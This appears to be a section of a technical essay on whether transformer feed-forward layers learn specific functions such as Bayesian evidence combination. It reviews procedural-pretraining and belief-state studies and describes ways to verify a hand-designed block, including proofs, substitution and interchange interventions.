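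Some doubt remains about MLP-only transfer, because normalisation constants belong to neither attention nor the feed-forward layers. Shinnick and colleagues' notation divides a model into embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers, with no separate term for these constants. If some of them were transferred along with the feed-forward weights, their scale could account for part of the effect.

To test the objection directly, Shinnick and colleagues took the best pretrained model for each task and shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps every value but puts it in a random place, which preserves the scale and destroys any structure. They also tried adding random noise of increasing size. The "gain kept" column gives the share of the improvement over random weights that remained after shuffling:

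| Task | Random start | Pretrained | Shuffled | Gain kept | Largest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 7% | 32.9 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 7% | 56.4 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 47% | 83.6 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 72% | 37.9 |
| Next word in simple stories | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 64% | 40.2 |

Shuffling the weights removes almost all of the gain on the haystack task and on addition, which is convincing evidence against the objection. On sorting, shuffled weights still give 94.2%, which mostly supports the objection. The results for reversed addition vary too much between runs to support either conclusion.

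The last row is the most relevant to English, though its gain is small. It comes from a two-layer model that was pretrained on nested brackets and then used to predict the final word of a short passage from a collection of children's stories. Almost two thirds of the gain remains after shuffling, so Shinnick and colleagues say that language modelling and sorting may benefit partly from better weight sizes.

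Adding noise to the weights is a less informative control, because it does more than erase useful structure. At the largest noise level, sorting accuracy falls to 37.9%, less than half of what random weights achieve, even though random weights have no useful structure. On reversed addition, moderate noise happened to give 91.0% accuracy, slightly more than the intact weights, while small noise gave only 74.0%.

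Jiang and colleagues also trained on shuffled data, in which the same symbols appeared in random order so that the rule no longer applied. Accuracy on the haystack task fell from 98.3% with the best intact data to 10.3%, and on addition from 87.8% to 52.0%. On multiplication, a little of the gain remained, with 48.4% for shuffled data compared with 63.5% for intact data and 42.7% for random weights, though the ranges of results for shuffled data and random weights overlap. This control shows that the model benefits from learning a rule, but it doesn't rule out an effect of weight scale, because learning a rule might be what moves the weights to a good scale.

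None of these controls tests the feed-forward weights alone. The pretrained model in the haystack row used attention-only transfer, so the experiment used no pretrained feed-forward weights, and the controls in the other rows alter the attention and feed-forward layers together. Jiang and colleagues report their controls for the algorithmic tasks but not for C4, where MLP-only transfer did best. The evidence on that result is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that the scale of feed-forward weights alone was useless, but the story model kept most of its gain after shuffling.

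A simple experiment would do much to decide between them. A researcher could shuffle the pretrained feed-forward weights within each layer, move them into a new model and train it on C4. If the model still reached the baseline loss with 42% of the text, the head start would not depend on any function the layers had learned.

### A better start, but from which function?

If the shuffled weights were useless, that would clearly show that the feed-forward layers carried some structure. We still would not know which function they computed, because both papers measure only loss or accuracy after further training.

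Training on the Set task doesn't determine how the model divides the computation between attention and the feed-forward layers. To continue the output after "1 2 2 |", the model has to find the symbols in the input and leave out those it has already written. Attention could collect both groups and a feed-forward layer could subtract the written symbols from the input symbols, or attention could do nearly all of the computation.

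Some results suggest that the language model does not use the rule itself. Set, Union and Sort have different correct outputs, but all three help with C4. For Set and Union, Jiang and colleagues got the best results on C4 by starting from models that had learned the rule moderately well, rather than from models with a lower loss on the rule or models that had hardly learned it. If the language model were reusing the operation, we would expect a more accurate version to help more. That did happen with Sort, where results on C4 improved steadily as the loss on sorting fell.

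The number of different symbols also mattered. With the same rule, pretraining helped less on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when there were 25 or 50 symbols than when there were about 100. This may be because a larger set of symbols forces the model to keep many vectors apart, which is useful for English whatever the rule. Two to four million tokens of procedural data, a fraction of one percent of the C4 text, were enough for a clear improvement, and training on more did not reliably help.

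MLP-only transfer also removes the encoding that the layers learned to use, so, like the joke block, they start with no other component writing meaningful inputs for them. At the start, the feed-forward weights can bring only relations among themselves, such as a layer 8 neuron that reads the direction a layer 3 neuron writes to. The new attention layers may later learn to supply the old inputs, or training may repurpose the same neurons, and loss on English text can't distinguish these outcomes.

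A developer who trained the joke block would be in a better position, at least at first, because the block's inputs and output are part of its specification. The transferred layers measurably help a language model but have no specification to check them against. An experiment could combine the two approaches by giving a new language model blocks with known functions and testing whether it needs less training text than a model given shuffled versions of the same blocks.

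### Writing the useful weights down directly

Both papers end with the question of whether procedural pretraining could be skipped. Shinnick and colleagues think it seems wasteful to expand a simple rule into millions of examples just to obtain starting weights. They suggest describing the structure that appears in pretrained models and writing it directly into the weights, which they call closed-form initialisation. Jiang and colleagues add that the data contain very little information, because a few lines of code can generate them, so a formula might in principle replace the training.

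A short program can still take a long time to run, though. The program that generates the data, the training code and the random seed together form a short description of the pretrained weights, but getting the weights from that description means running the training, which is the computation the formula is meant to avoid. A useful formula would have to produce the same structure faster, and the small amount of information in the data is no reason to think such a formula exists.

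Work on another kind of generated data makes this concern more concrete. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passes random strings through randomly initialised neural networks and trains a transformer on the results. The networks add patterns but no knowledge of any task, yet the trained transformer predicts simple test data, including English text and code, better than chance without having trained on any such data. Bloem argues that the value of the generated data depends on how much computation produced it, and describes the approach as trading computation for data. If that is also true of rules such as Set and Union, a formula could capture the simplest part of the benefit and miss the part that takes many steps to produce.

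Formulas already exist for setting some of a transformer's initial parameters. Jiang and colleagues cite mimetic initialisation, a 2023 method that sets attention weights by hand so that, as in pretrained models, they attend more to nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues found a simpler one after noticing that synthetic pretraining had lowered the normalisation constants before attention. Setting all of these constants to 0.2 instead of the usual 1.0, with every other weight at its ordinary random start, raised the summarisation score from 18.9 to 28.2. Over the six tasks, this change closed an average of 21% of the gap to text pretraining.

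The number 0.2 is about as short as a closed form can be, and anyone can understand it completely. It makes the network easier to train, but it doesn't compute anything about the input. A formula for the feed-forward weights could likewise help training without explaining what the layers compute. A developer who wants those layers to carry out a known function would therefore have to start from the function and then test whether it helps.

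## Do transformers trained on exact probability problems learn the expected calculation?

When a model trains on sorting or on removing repeats, nobody decides which part of the task its feed-forward layers should do. Probability problems with exact answers have the same drawback, but the result is easier to examine. Researchers can check the model's answers against the correct probabilities for every input, then look inside the model for the intermediate steps that Bayes' rule suggests it might use.

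### Training on samples from a prior

Suppose a program picks a coin's bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1, flips the coin ten times and asks a network to predict the eleventh flip. It repeats this millions of times with a new coin each time. The network never receives the bias or a formula. But under the usual training objective for language models, it would get the lowest possible average loss by predicting heads with probability (h + 1)/12, where h is the number of heads in the first ten flips. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If seven of the ten flips are heads, the probability is 8/12, or about 0.67.

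In 2021, Müller and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called prior-data fitted networks. A researcher writes a program that samples whole prediction tasks from a prior, then trains a network on them. Given a new dataset as input, the trained network approximates the Bayesian prediction without further training. In closely related work from 2025, Reuter and colleagues used transformers for full Bayesian inference in several standard families of statistical models, with results comparable to those of exact methods that require heavy computation. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) cites this work.

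The training objective determines the best output but not how the network calculates it. For the coin, one network could count the heads and look up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 11 possible counts. Another could assign a probability to each of many possible biases and update those probabilities after every flip. Both would answer 0.67 after seven heads in ten flips, but only the second would represent how likely different biases are.

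### Elimination and hidden states

Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 2.7 million weights each, on tasks that have exact answers and far too many cases to memorise. In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The model receives some of the pairs and predicts the output for an input not among them. After 16 pairs, four outputs are left, so each has a probability of 1/4.

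They compared the entropy of the model's prediction, in bits, with the entropy of the correct answer. For example, the correct entropy is 2 bits when four outputs are equally likely. Over 2,000 new pairings, the model's entropy was off by 0.003 bits on average. This is a very simple kind of Bayesian inference, though, because each pair rules out one output with certainty. The model only has to keep track of the used outputs and divide the probability evenly among the rest, without weighing strong evidence against weak evidence.

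A second task is closer to the joke block. It uses hidden Markov models, systems that move at random between hidden states and emit visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. There were five states and five symbols, and each sequence began with a description of a newly drawn system. To update its belief after each symbol, an ideal observer calculates

new belief in s ∝ P(symbol | s) × Σ P(s | s′) × (old belief in s′)

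where the sum runs over all previous states s′, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The sum accounts for possible moves between states, and the multiplication is Bayes' rule.

The model trained on sequences with 20 predictions. Agarwal and colleagues then tested it on longer ones, along with a version trained without attention in its top two layers. The table shows the average error in bits:

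| Predictions per sequence | Full transformer | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full model's error grows smoothly beyond the training length of 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model learned a rule it can apply at any position, and the smooth growth does make it unlikely that the model memorised a separate solution for each position. But an exact rule would work equally well at any length, and the error is about 380 times as large at length 50 as at 20, so the model has probably learned an approximation that fits the training length best.

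The smallest errors also need some caution. Two distributions can have the same entropy but differ, as when one gives a joke a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden-state task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two reported numbers can't both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence that small allows an average distance of at most about 0.007, or 0.015 under a convention that doubles it. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the figure in the table. It seems safe to say that small transformers can come within a few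 hundredths of a bit of the correct answer, but the finer precision is less certain.

### How much do the feed-forward layers do?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers perform most of the numerical Bayesian update, while attention mainly gathers the relevant information. If this is right, ordinary training already divides the work between them roughly as the joke block requires.

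The ablations don't establish that the feed-forward layers perform the calculation. Removing any one layer of the elimination model increased the error more than tenfold, but each removal took out both attention and the feed-forward layer, and no test removed only the feed-forward layers. When attention heads were removed one at a time, a single head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. The last column of the table shows the error when the top two layers have only their feed-forward parts. At 50 predictions it is 1.79 bits, which is large given that a uniform guess among five outcomes has an entropy of only 2.32 bits. Attention in those layers is therefore essential for long sequences.

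The direct evidence comes from a linear probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to predict the correct entropy from the residual stream just before a component, then applied just after it. They report that the probe's error fell most across the feed-forward layers. This shows at most that those layers make the model's uncertainty easier to read in a particular direction. Entropy is a single number and doesn't specify which outcomes are likely, as the posterior does. In the elimination task, as long as no input repeats, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs the model has seen, so a probe could succeed there by reading the position in the sequence. The caption to the probe results also gives two opposite rules for telling an improvement from a deterioration.

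Agarwal and colleagues also trained networks with no attention, which received the whole context as one long input. These had errors of 1.85 bits on elimination and about 0.4 bits on hidden states. Their conclusion that such networks (MLPs) fail at every basic operation of Bayesian inference is too broad. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained plain MLPs to predict the next value from several examples of a noisy linear relationship, with new coefficients for each set. With enough training compute, the MLPs came close to the Bayes-optimal error, as transformers did. The MLPs fell behind as the number of examples grew and failed completely beyond 26 examples.

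Feed-forward networks can thus learn Bayesian prediction when given a small, fixed amount of evidence. The joke block would meet this condition, because attention would supply it with two clues. The failures of MLPs on long sequences are more relevant to finding and collecting evidence, which the block would not have to do.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

Other experiments test whether the posterior itself can be read from the model's activations. The belief state of a hidden Markov model is the set of probabilities an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state from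 the 64 numbers in the final residual stream.

The possible belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered much the same pattern from the model. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point. So the model's activations contain the posterior in a form that is easy to read. However, this result is for the whole model and doesn't show which components calculated the posterior.

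Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated whether models with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer learn the expected calculation. The ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, and each update depends on the previous result. An attention layer can't do this because it processes all the symbols at once. Piotrowski and colleagues propose that the layer starts from the base rate of each state and adds a separate correction for every symbol, equal to the change that symbol would cause if it were the only one observed.

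For example, take a version of Mess3 in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. Each state has its own symbol, which it emits 60% of the time. If the observer keeps seeing the symbol A, the two calculations give these probabilities for state A:

| Symbols so far | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
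| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A A A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A repeated indefinitely | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum gives too much weight to evidence that agrees. Its corrections also shrink by a constant factor per step of distance, here 0.55, because an old symbol is less informative about the present state. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the attention weights of the trained models, and the residual stream after attention had the geometric pattern expected from the sum. They also predicted that one attention head would be too few if the system changes state often enough, because an old symbol's correction then changes sign at every step and attention weights can't be negative. Single-head models did worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

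After the feed-forward layer, the pattern closely matched the exact beliefs. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it must supply the difference. After three A's, it has to lower the probability of state A from about 0.827 to 0.788. No other component of a one-layer model could make this correction, so this is the clearest evidence so far that training makes a feed-forward layer perform a particular probabilistic function.

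But the feed-forward layer corrects a sum in which attention has already combined all the evidence incorrectly, rather than performing the textbook Bayesian update. A standard block for Bayes' rule in that place would have received the wrong inputs, unless attention had learned to work differently around it. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the correction only as a continuous warping of the space and leave its mathematical form for later work. Their formula for attention also fits best when each state emits its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time. With more informative symbols, the sum can exceed 1.

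Other processes don't allow such a neat division. Shai and colleagues also used one that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. Neither random bit alone helps predict the third, so a model can't predict it by adding a separate correction for each. The model still represented the 36 possible belief states, but the regression could recover them only from the residual streams of all layers together, so a developer would not have found the posterior in any single layer.

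Longer training may not make the calculation exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Both their predictions and the beliefs recovered by probes kept improving. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe error fell for about the first 30 million, but later rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may be approaching a representation close to the Bayesian posterior but not identical to it, because a finite transformer cannot express the posterior exactly. One run is weak evidence, and his simple mathematical model of the process did not match the measurements quantitatively. If he is right, a block with an exact function would give slightly different answers from those the surrounding network is converging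 on, and further training could move the block away from its specification.

Belief states also appear in full-sized language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states.

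Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the residual stream that the probes read. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they wrote in the appropriate belief, but became much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one, so the models do use this part of the stream. However, the models' final predictions are less exact than the probes might suggest. On the four processes examined most closely, the main model did about as well as a predictor that remembers only the last 4 to 11 letters. The intermediate layers often contained enough information for better predictions than the model finally made, so the rest of a model may not make full use of an accurate posterior in the stream.

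### Is every transformer already Bayesian?

Coppola makes a far bolder claim. If a transformer's feed-forward layers use the sigmoid as their activation, he argues, it performs Bayesian inference whatever its weights are. His argument concerns belief propagation, an algorithm for finding probabilities in a network of related yes-or-no statements. Each statement collects probabilities from its neighbours and combines them into a new one, and all of them repeat this until the results settle. If the connections form no loops, the final probabilities are exact. In Coppola's account, attention does the collecting and the feed-forward layer does the combining:

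new belief = σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the neighbours' probabilities, and logit turns each into log-odds. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, the formula adds the two log-odds, as the joke block would.

Coppola proves the claim for arbitrary weights by taking the network of statements from the transformer itself. The attention weights define the connections between statements, and the feed-forward weights define how each statement combines its messages. The transformer's calculation then has to match belief propagation on that network, and Coppola calls the proof definitional. The proof also holds for random weights, so a developer can't use it to tell whether training has given a layer a useful function, or whether the statements in the network correspond to anything in the world.

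Coppola also describes specific weights that are meant to carry out exact belief propagation. Each statement becomes a token with eight numbers, including its current belief and the index of a neighbour. Two attention heads copy the neighbours' beliefs into the token's vector, and the feed-forward layer combines them. He reports that the proof assistant Lean has verified the construction, but the paper's description doesn't work as written. To find a neighbour, a head multiplies the neighbour's index by each token's own index and chooses the token with the highest product. With indices of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a search for 0.5 gives products of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, so the head chooses the last token instead of the middle one. Also storing the square of each index would fix this.

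A more important gap for our purposes is that the heads copy plain probabilities, whereas the formula takes log-odds. If a layer adds 0.8 and 0.7 and applies the sigmoid, it returns 0.818 instead of the correct 0.903. Some other component must first convert the probabilities to log-odds, and the conversion has to happen again before every further round because the layer outputs a probability.

According to Coppola's uniqueness result, exact posteriors require w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0. A neighbour with probability 0.5 has log-odds of zero and should change nothing, so the output must equal m₀ for every m₀, which is possible only if w₀ = 1 and b = 0. The same argument gives w₁ = 1. But it assumes that the layer already has this form and that its answers are exact. It therefore doesn't establish what a trained network computes internally when its answers are only close, or when it uses GELU or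 SwiGLU layers, as language models normally do.

Coppola's name for the operation is also misleading. He says the feed-forward layer computes OR, but the formula is not noisy-OR. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.3, noisy-OR gives 0.44, because either cause alone might be enough, while Coppola's formula gives 0.10, because both inputs count as evidence against. In one of his examples, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that they date. If a date requires both to like each other, the probability can't be higher than 0.4. The formula would be right only if 0.8 and 0.4 were the probabilities of a date given each of two independent clues, starting from even odds.

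The training experiment is simpler than the theory suggests. Coppola generated 20,000 small problems, each with two yes-or-no variables and a table of four positive numbers, one for each combination of values. A two-layer transformer learned to output the probability of "yes" for each variable, with an average error of 0.00075 on new problems. That is accurate, but consider what the task requires. If the four numbers are f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁, the answer for the first variable is

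(f₁₀ + f₁₁) / (f₀₀ + f₀₁ + f₁₀ + f₁₁)

For 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this is 1.4/2 = 0.7. The model has to add and divide, but it never combines two independent pieces of evidence, so the experiment doesn't test log-odds addition. The trained model used ReLU, and Coppola concedes that its internal steps need not match those in his proof. A further 500 trials on networks with loops were also accurate, but they ran belief propagation directly, without a transformer.

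Coppola's single-author preprint contains at least one basic error. It gives the trained model's size as about 5,000 weights, but two standard layers of the stated width have 8,192 weights in attention alone. The preprint is useful to developers because it describes a clear target, a feed-forward layer that adds two log-odds and applies a sigmoid. Whether training produces such a layer remains untested.

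### A prior or a mechanism?

Researchers also disagree about what this kind of training transfers to later tasks. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) proposed that training a network on tasks sampled from a Bayesian prior distils that prior into the network. Goodale and colleagues (2025) argue that the training transfers neural mechanisms, not the prior.

Suppose the sampled tasks mostly follow simple rules, and some require counting. A network that has learned the prior should favour the simpler of two rules that fit new data equally well, and sampling complex rules more often should weaken this preference. A network that has learned a mechanism for counting should learn any counting task faster, however rare such tasks were in the sample. Improvement on later tasks is compatible with both views, so researchers have to vary the sampled tasks to tell them apart.

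The second view is more favorable to the proposal, which aims to carry a mechanism, the feed-forward block, into a new model. It would also help explain why pretraining on different rules, such as Set and Sort, can benefit the same language model, if those rules train some of the same operations. But a mechanism can improve learning even if it is spread across many layers and nobody knows what it computes.

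In the joke example, correct answers alone don't reveal how a transformer calculates them. Three transformers could all answer 0.903 for clues of 0.8 and 0.7, and be correct for every other pair, while using different calculations. In one, a feed-forward layer adds the log-odds and applies the sigmoid. In another, two attention heads write their log-odds in the same direction, so the residual stream adds them and the feed-forward layer only converts the sum to a probability. The third carries the sum to the output, where the final softmax converts it, so the calculation needs no feed-forward layer. A probe for the combined log-odds would succeed in all three. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change values inside the model and check whether the answer changes as it should under each calculation. Balcells and colleagues did this for beliefs in the residual stream, but none of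 these studies did it for the function of a single feed-forward layer.

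## How would one check that a block carries out its function?

The developer of the joke block already knows where the calculation happens and what it should compute, σ(a + b), where a and b are the log-odds of a joke given each clue alone. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher has to find the calculation before testing it. The developer can run six checks, two that need only the block and four that need the model around it. Each can catch mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

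### Testing the block alone

The simplest check compares the block's outputs with the formula on inputs that were not in its training data. For summed log-odds between −8 and 8, the 33-neuron sigmoid recipe's error is at most about 0.03 in log-odds. But the log-odds of two clues of 0.001 each add up to −13.8, and for that input the version of the recipe that is flat below −8 returns 0.0003 instead of about 0.000001.

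This error is 0.0005 bits as a KL divergence but 5.8 in log-odds. As with the training loss, the right measure depends on how later layers use the block's output.

Random tests can also miss errors. If 10,000 random inputs produce no error above 0.05 in log-odds, the developer can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs drawn from the same distribution. The block's inputs on real text may be distributed very differently, so the bound may not hold for them.

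### Covering every input in a region

For a small ReLU block, the developer can check the function more thoroughly than by sampling inputs. Each neuron has a boundary, the set of inputs x where wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0. It outputs zero on one side and a linear function of x on the other. No neuron switches on or off between boundaries, so the whole block is linear there.

The sigmoid recipe has 32 such pieces between −8 and 8. On each one, the output is ms + k, where s = a + b and m and k are constants. The gap between this line and σ(s) can be largest only at an end of the piece or where the line and the curve have the same slope:

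σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) = m

This equation has at most two solutions, so checking four points per piece, or 128 in total, is enough to bound the error for infinitely many inputs. On the piece from 1 to 1.5, for example, the slopes are equal at s = 1.251. The block returns 0.7745 there, and the sigmoid is 0.7774, so the error on this piece is never more than 0.003.

In a trained block, each neuron may weigh a and b differently. The boundaries of fifty neurons are then fifty lines that cut the plane of a and b into at most 1 + 50 + (50 × 49)/2 = 1,276 pieces, which is still easy to check. But the block may also respond to the other 766 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and fifty boundaries can cut a 768-dimensional space into 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a million billion.

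Training usually leaves small weights in those other directions, and even small weights can make a proven bound useless. Suppose each neuron's leftover weights have length 0.001, the output weights have size 1, and the rest of the stream has length 50. Each activation can then shift by 0.05 and the block's output by fifty times as much, or 2.5, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability. In practice the shifts would mostly cancel, but a proof must cover the worst case. The developer can avoid the problem by setting the leftover weights to zero.

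Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met a similar difficulty in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, when they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of whole transformers. Each of their 151 small models receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. The models have one attention head and no feed-forward layer. Their attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and they copy whatever they attend to.

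The most reliable proof runs a model on all 16.8 million inputs. Knowing how the models work allows shorter proofs. For example, Gross and colleagues show that a model that is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be correct on related sequences with four. The table gives the average results:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
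| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, so the guarantees are lower because of the proofs. Leaving out one trick for combining error bounds reduced the last figure to 34.9%. The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. One matrix that governs attention is a product of several others. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each factor and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

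They also found that more faithful explanations tend to give higher guarantees for proofs of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source. A proof looks feasible for a block with two inputs and a known formula, but unlikely for the language model around it, since Gross and colleagues needed all this work for models with neither feed-forward layers nor normalisation.

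A bilinear block can be checked more directly. Apart from constant and linear terms, its output along v is xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric 768 × 768 matrix that the developer can calculate from the weights. If the block multiplies p and q, B should contain ½ in the two entries that pair u₁ with u₂ and zero everywhere else. B has 295,296 independent entries, and a program can inspect all of them without running the model.

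Pearce, Dooms and colleagues simplify such matrices by finding their eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or flips. For this block, only two eigenvectors would have nonzero eigenvalues, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 with eigenvalue −½. These eigenvectors and eigenvalues express the identity pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, so the developer could recognise multiplication from the weights alone.

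The same approach can extend to attention. Attention in a tensor-transformer also consists of products, so researchers can calculate how any two components interact without running data through the model. If they trained one on a toy language whose rules they wrote, they could check their reading of the weights against those rules. They would still need to read the weights carefully, because a rule that makes a word more likely can appear as the product of two negative numbers. Such readings are also only approximate in most current language models, whose SwiGLU layers are only nearly bilinear.

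### What reaches the block inside the model?

A proof about the block covers only the inputs assumed in it, so the developer also has to check the inputs the block receives. This requires passages with known clues, such as the generated ones described earlier. For each passage, the developer records the values along u₁ and u₂ after normalisation and compares them with the correct log-odds.

Suppose the block always receives both log-odds at 0.8 times their correct size. For clues with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, their total is then 1.787 instead of 2.234, and the block returns 0.857 instead of 0.903. A linear probe would miss this fault because it learns its own scale and could still recover the correct log-odds perfectly. The comparison has to use the directions and scale in the specification.

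Nobody knows the correct log-odds on ordinary text, but the developer can still measure how often the block's inputs fall outside the tested range. If 2% of them do, the proof does not cover the block's behavior on those inputs.

If the expected numbers are missing from u₁, a probe can help find out whether the information is elsewhere, but it can't show that the model uses that information. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* therefore combines probes with interventions. It examines transformers that solve algorithmic tasks on examples unlike their training data, and compares each with a program for the same task written in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP.

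For several algorithms, linear probes could recover the program's intermediate results from the model's activations. Intervening on the parts of the activations that the probes read showed that the models needed those parts for high accuracy. This is good evidence that the models use the intermediate results, but weaker evidence that they follow the program, because a model could use the same quantities and combine them differently.

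### Substituting the exact function

The developer can also remove the block and put the formula in its place. As the model processes text, a program takes a and b, calculates σ(a + b) exactly and writes the result along v. If the block was already doing this, the model's loss should hardly change. A common summary is

loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

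For example, if the original loss is 3.0, removing the block might raise it to 4.0, while replacing the block with the formula might raise it only to 3.1. The loss recovered would then be (4.0 − 3.1)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 90%.

A score of 90% may still be poor. The missing 0.1 is a larger increase in loss than the 0.06 that resulted when Gerber halved all the feed-forward layers in his language model. The increase may also be unevenly spread, so the model could score 90% even if it had completely lost its ability to recognise irony. If the whole increase came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would have risen by 10, and the model would give the right word about 1/22,000 of its former probability.

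The score also depends on how the developer removes the block. If a blank output disrupts later layers enough to raise the loss to 8.0, the same substitution scores 98%. Replacing the block's output with its average usually gives a fairer baseline. Removing a fifty-neuron block, however, may raise the overall loss by only 0.001, which makes the score mostly noise. It makes more sense to measure the loss on passages where the answer depends on both clues, and to report all three losses along with the score.

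Substitution cannot detect whether the block's inputs, a and b, are meaningful. The formula receives the same a and b as the block did, so if they are meaningless, both produce the same meaningless output and the loss recovered is still 100%.

### Copying evidence from one run to another

An interchange intervention sets a variable inside a model to the value it would have for a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such interventions to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, which requires the same change to have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

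For the joke block, the developer first runs the model on a passage with clues of 0.8 and 0.7, for which the right answer is 0.903. The second passage has clues of 0.2 and 0.4, for which the right answer is 0.143. The developer then repeats the first run but copies in the number that represents the first clue in the second passage. The evidence is now 0.2 and 0.7, so the answer must change to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14/0.38 ≈ 0.368

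Neither passage has this answer, so the model can get it right only by combining evidence from both.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example of why checking outputs alone is not enough. It compares two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One looks for the pair with a single rule, while the other checks each letter separately and combines the results. When Tracr compiled both into transformers, their outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters.

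Interventions can separate the three transformers that all answered 0.903 by different routes. The developer copies either the direction that seems to hold the first clue, just before the feed-forward layer, or the layer's whole output:

| Calculation | After copying the first clue's direction | After copying the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| The feed-forward layer adds the log-odds and converts the sum | 0.368 | 0.143 |
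| The residual stream adds them and the feed-forward layer converts the sum | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| The residual stream adds them and the final softmax converts the sum | 0.143 | 0.903 |

If the residual stream has already added the log-odds, the copied direction holds their sum and so includes the second clue as well as the first. The developer has to compare probabilities here, because 0.368 and 0.143 would give the same result in a test that recorded only whether the model favours "joke" or "not joke".

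One successful swap proves little, so the developer repeats it with many pairs of passages and measures how far the answers are from the formula's. (The same comparison can also serve as a training objective.)

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is stricter because it also tests whether features that should be irrelevant have an effect. The researcher states which features of the input each component depends on, then replaces the component's activations with ones from random inputs that share those features. If the block depends only on a and b, the developer can take a from one passage, b from another and the rest of the block's input from unrelated text, and the model should perform as well as before. A clear drop in performance would mean that the block also responds to something the specification leaves out. But the result is usually an average, so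 errors that help on some passages can hide errors that hurt on others.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as an even stricter version of such tests. They replace the unexplained parts of a model with the values that would reduce its performance the most, whereas causal scrubbing uses random values.

### Does anything else do or undo the block's work?

Even a correct block may be redundant, so the developer can test how much the model relies on it by comparing two versions of the same swap. One copies the 0.2 into the residual stream, where all later components can read it, and the other copies it only into the block's input. If both give 0.368, the answer depends on the block. If the second gives 0.64, about halfway between 0.903 and 0.368, other components are probably doing the same calculation from the original clue, and the model averages the results.

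Removing the block is a less reliable way to test whether it is redundant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components that are normally inactive on a task but become active when researchers disable another part. A model may therefore perform well without a block that it normally uses.

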